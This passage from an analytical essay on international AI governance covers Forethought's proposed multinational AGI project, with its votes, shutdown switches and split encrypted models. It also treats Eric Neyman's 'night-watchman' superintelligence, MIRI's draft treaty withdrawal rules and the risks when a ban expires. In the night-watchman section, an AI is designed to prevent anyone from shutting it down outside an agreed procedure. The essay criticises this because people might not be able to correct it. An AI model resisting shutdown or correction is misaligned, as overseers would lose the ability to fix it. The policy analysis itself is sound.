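Votes would be allocated according to shares, but companies would have no votes. Forethought wants the voting weights fixed because a country with AGI might multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, to win more votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

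The founders would hold 67 per cent of the shares, just over two-thirds. If they agreed, they could outvote all other countries combined, although they have only about 9 per cent of the world's people. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 68 per cent. Only the rule about founders' consent would then stop it from making major decisions alone.

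Several physical safeguards would restrain the United States. Half of the data centres would be in other founders' territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would also, if technically feasible, encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them.

The arrangement would be interim. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the draft has no provision for a missed deadline, so the country with the most votes might benefit from delay. A default would help, such as suspending new training until members agreed.

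In a note on the EA Forum, Forethought also proposes a one-month convention. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development when an expert panel judged that explosive progress was beginning. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to help draft treaties on AI, new weapons and the protection of democracy. Intelsat's members took more than two years to agree on the text of their permanent rules, so a month looks very short, even with AI to help. Forethought accepts that the United States would probably still make the final decisions and might soon become too powerful for any treaty to bind.

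### Should only democracies govern the project?

Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would fear domination by the others and demand checks, and because relatively few democratic leaders want to be dictators. It also thinks that including every country would add little moral diversity. Expanding from hundreds of millions of people to eight billion increases the number represented only about tenfold, compared with a hundred-million-fold increase from one ruler to a hundred million people.

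The argument about diversity is based on the number of people and ignores how much their interests differ. The billions of people left out are poorer on average than the founders' citizens, and a coalition could make decisions at their expense that they couldn't reverse. Forethought calls its list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

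Being a democracy is also not enough to become a founder. India is not on the list, and Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. The founders are close US intelligence partners and countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry, so they have leverage to bargain with Washington.

The most serious objection to using this design for a worldwide floor is that it makes China less likely to take part, which Forethought admits could lead to racing or conflict. If China, the second AI power, stayed out, it would be free to do whatever the floor forbade. If it joined after the founders, it could not block anything they agreed on. The design may suit a coalition that wants to govern its own AI project, but a worldwide floor needs China's consent, and China would probably demand more power in return.

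### An AI that only keeps the peace

Another proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* by AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman, would give enforcement to a superintelligence with a few narrow duties. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of rival superintelligences that it could not trust, and would leave ordinary crime to governments. The name comes from an idea Robert Nozick popularised, the night-watchman state, which does little more than protect people from violence and theft.

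Under Neyman's proposal, the major powers would first agree on the written duties of a "night watchman" AI. They would then monitor its training closely enough to be confident that nobody had given it secret loyalties. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would warn Russia that the invasion would fail and, if necessary, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus. Neyman would not name the United States or China in that rule, because they might no longer matter in a century.

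Neyman's night watchman would have duties beyond the floor. It would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early and from using "underhanded" tactics in negotiations, a term that could cover a great deal of ordinary diplomacy. It would also have to prevent anyone from shutting it down except by the agreed procedure, so people might be unable to correct it if it misinterpreted its duties. Neyman assumes that developers have basically learned to build AI they can trust, which they have not done yet.

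Neyman suggests that the United States and China each build their own night watchman if they could not trust a single machine. The Chinese one might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one everybody else. The two watchmen could still disagree, for example over an invasion of Taiwan.

One commenter prefers several night watchmen with completely separate jurisdictions, so that people could move to the one that suited them. Some would be lax about AI, which the commenter sees as protection against worldwide totalitarianism.

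Separate jurisdictions would work well for rules beyond the minimum safety rules, but not for the minimum itself, because people could build a catastrophic AI in any jurisdiction that enforced it laxly. If ten jurisdictions each had their own enforcement AI, and each AI had an independent 5 per cent chance of a flaw that let somebody build a catastrophic AI, the chance of at least one such flaw would be about 40 per cent. It would still be extremely unlikely that all ten would turn against the people they protect.

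Forethought finds the same trade-off between making night watchmen in space identical and making them varied. It would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the machines would enforce only the narrow code, and it says nobody should trust any current government with such power.

The more promising version divides the work within each case. Neyman suggests that one system could decide what to do, another could check that the decision was within the rules, and a third could carry it out. A single flawed system could then block action, but could not easily act alone. This works only if the parties really are independent, which is also true of chip licences that need several signatures.

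### Four cases

**A community that rejects AI.** A religious community that wants to live without AI may do so, because the floor against catastrophic AI does not require anyone to use it. Inspectors have no reason to visit if the community has no large chip clusters. Members who change their minds may leave. The country the community lives in decides whether it may make its own laws, since the floor does not settle disputes about local self-government. The community would have reason to object if the training limit fell so far that inspectors began monitoring ordinary computers, or if members could no longer get medical care or a bank account without AI.

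A province might declare independence with 50,000 AI chips inside its borders. MIRI's draft requires 14 days' notice before anybody transfers AI chips, but these chips would come under a new government without being moved. Under the settlement, the ban would still apply in the province and the inspectors would stay, whether or not the province has a right to independence.

The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 is a precedent for separating political independence from possession of nuclear weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. They kept their independence, joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons, and had sent the last warheads to Russia by 1996. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect their borders. Russia broke that promise to Ukraine in 2014, so another region might be reluctant to give up AI chips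 for a similar assurance.

A state that secedes could keep its AI data centre for lawful work if the government it left did not control the chips' licences. Otherwise, that government could use safety enforcement as a pretext to shut down computing that the region's hospitals rely on.

A laboratory would be free to move to another country to avoid audits for bias in hiring software, but audits for forbidden training would still apply there. One audit may check for both, so governments would have to define which parts apply everywhere. The new country's inspectors may also be less competent, so the laboratory could be required to transfer its past inspection records before its chips are licensed there.

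Suppose a member says that the United States and China have captured the regime and are using inspections to cripple their competitors. Under MIRI's draft, it may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must transfer any large chip clusters it does not disable to someone the Executive Council approves. Even if the accusation is true, the state would have to either disable the clusters and lose most of its AI, or entrust them to someone acceptable to the governments it accuses.

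A better rule would let the state leave the institution without leaving the ban. It could dismiss the old inspectors and choose new ones from an approved group of countries without advanced AI, while keeping its monitored chips. If its complaint were only a cover for a secret project, the new inspectors should find out. Many members switching inspectors would be a public warning that something was wrong. But states might look for lenient inspectors, so every group would need to meet a common standard, and somebody would have to judge whether it did.

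MIRI's draft mentions stronger barriers to withdrawal, including switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters, and data centres placed in third countries, which could seize them. These would make it harder for a state to leave for a dishonest reason, but equally hard to leave over an honest complaint.

### Who decides what the list means?

Somebody has to interpret the list, however short it is. In *AI 2040*, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that also covers the United States. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements are supposed to limit such contests of strength, and that neither country would make its economy so vulnerable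 without knowing how the two would settle disputes.

One of the scenario's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, but that in the meantime open research and the two sides' threat to each other's data centres would still improve on the present. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that better monitoring would not be enough, because the two sides would also have to trust the rules for classifying what the monitors found and the body that resolved disputes.

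An independent court could help if it had the power to narrow the list of banned activities but not to expand it. A state, a company or an accused researcher could ask it to rule that an activity was not on the list. Its judges could come from countries without advanced AI. Emergency bans could still lapse after thirty days, as in MIRI's draft, but all members would vote on whether to keep them.

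The court could still make a catastrophic mistake by allowing something dangerous, and a powerful government could ignore its rulings. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that every such plan has this problem, because any plan that avoids concentrating power has a similar version that gives concentrated power to the people carrying it out, and they will always prefer that version.

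This claim is too strong if the people who carry out the plan are rivals, since each has a reason to stop the others from taking over. But it describes well what the United States and China might do to everyone else. Written limits on the floor are therefore likely to hold only if other countries can penalize violations, for example by refusing to supply lithography machines or memory chips. A regime that took away this leverage would also weaken its own court.

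### When the ban expires

An expiry date keeps a ban from becoming permanent, but when the ban ends, a race can restart under more dangerous conditions. Plan A would pause progress in AI software while the world kept building chips. In Forethought's account of the plan, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power would make AI's rapid self-improvement about five times as fast.

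| Deal collapses in | Extra computing power | Speed of self-improvement | A process that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 5² = 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 5⁴ = 625 times | Less than a day |

The fivefold figure is only an estimate, and the real effect could be much smaller. But a government that expected an effect anywhere near that size would be tempted to break the deal before somebody else did.

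Making the ban permanent would not remove the danger. *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* predicts that a complete and permanent pause would collapse within years or decades, perhaps in worse geopolitical conditions. Frequent renewal votes would add to that risk. If members voted every five years and each vote had a 90 per cent chance of renewing the ban, it would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving the five votes needed to last thirty years.

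Governments could make the end of a ban less dangerous by limiting how many chips are added while it lasts. Forethought leans towards this, partly because it is easier to build more chips later than to persuade people to destroy valuable ones. The drawback is that any progress would have to come from better software. This could produce smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read, and software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

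The inspectors' powers could also expire separately from the ban, leaving national laws against the most dangerous work in force after the international agency closed. Those laws would restrain companies in countries that enforced them, but not a government that wanted to race ahead in AI development.

The ban could also end in steps. If members did not renew a training limit of 10^24 FLOP, it could rise tenfold each year instead of disappearing, and would reach 10^27 after three years. Researchers could test the new models at each step, and another vote could stop the next increase. But inspectors would have to enforce each new limit, so they would need to keep some of their powers for years after members had voted to end them.
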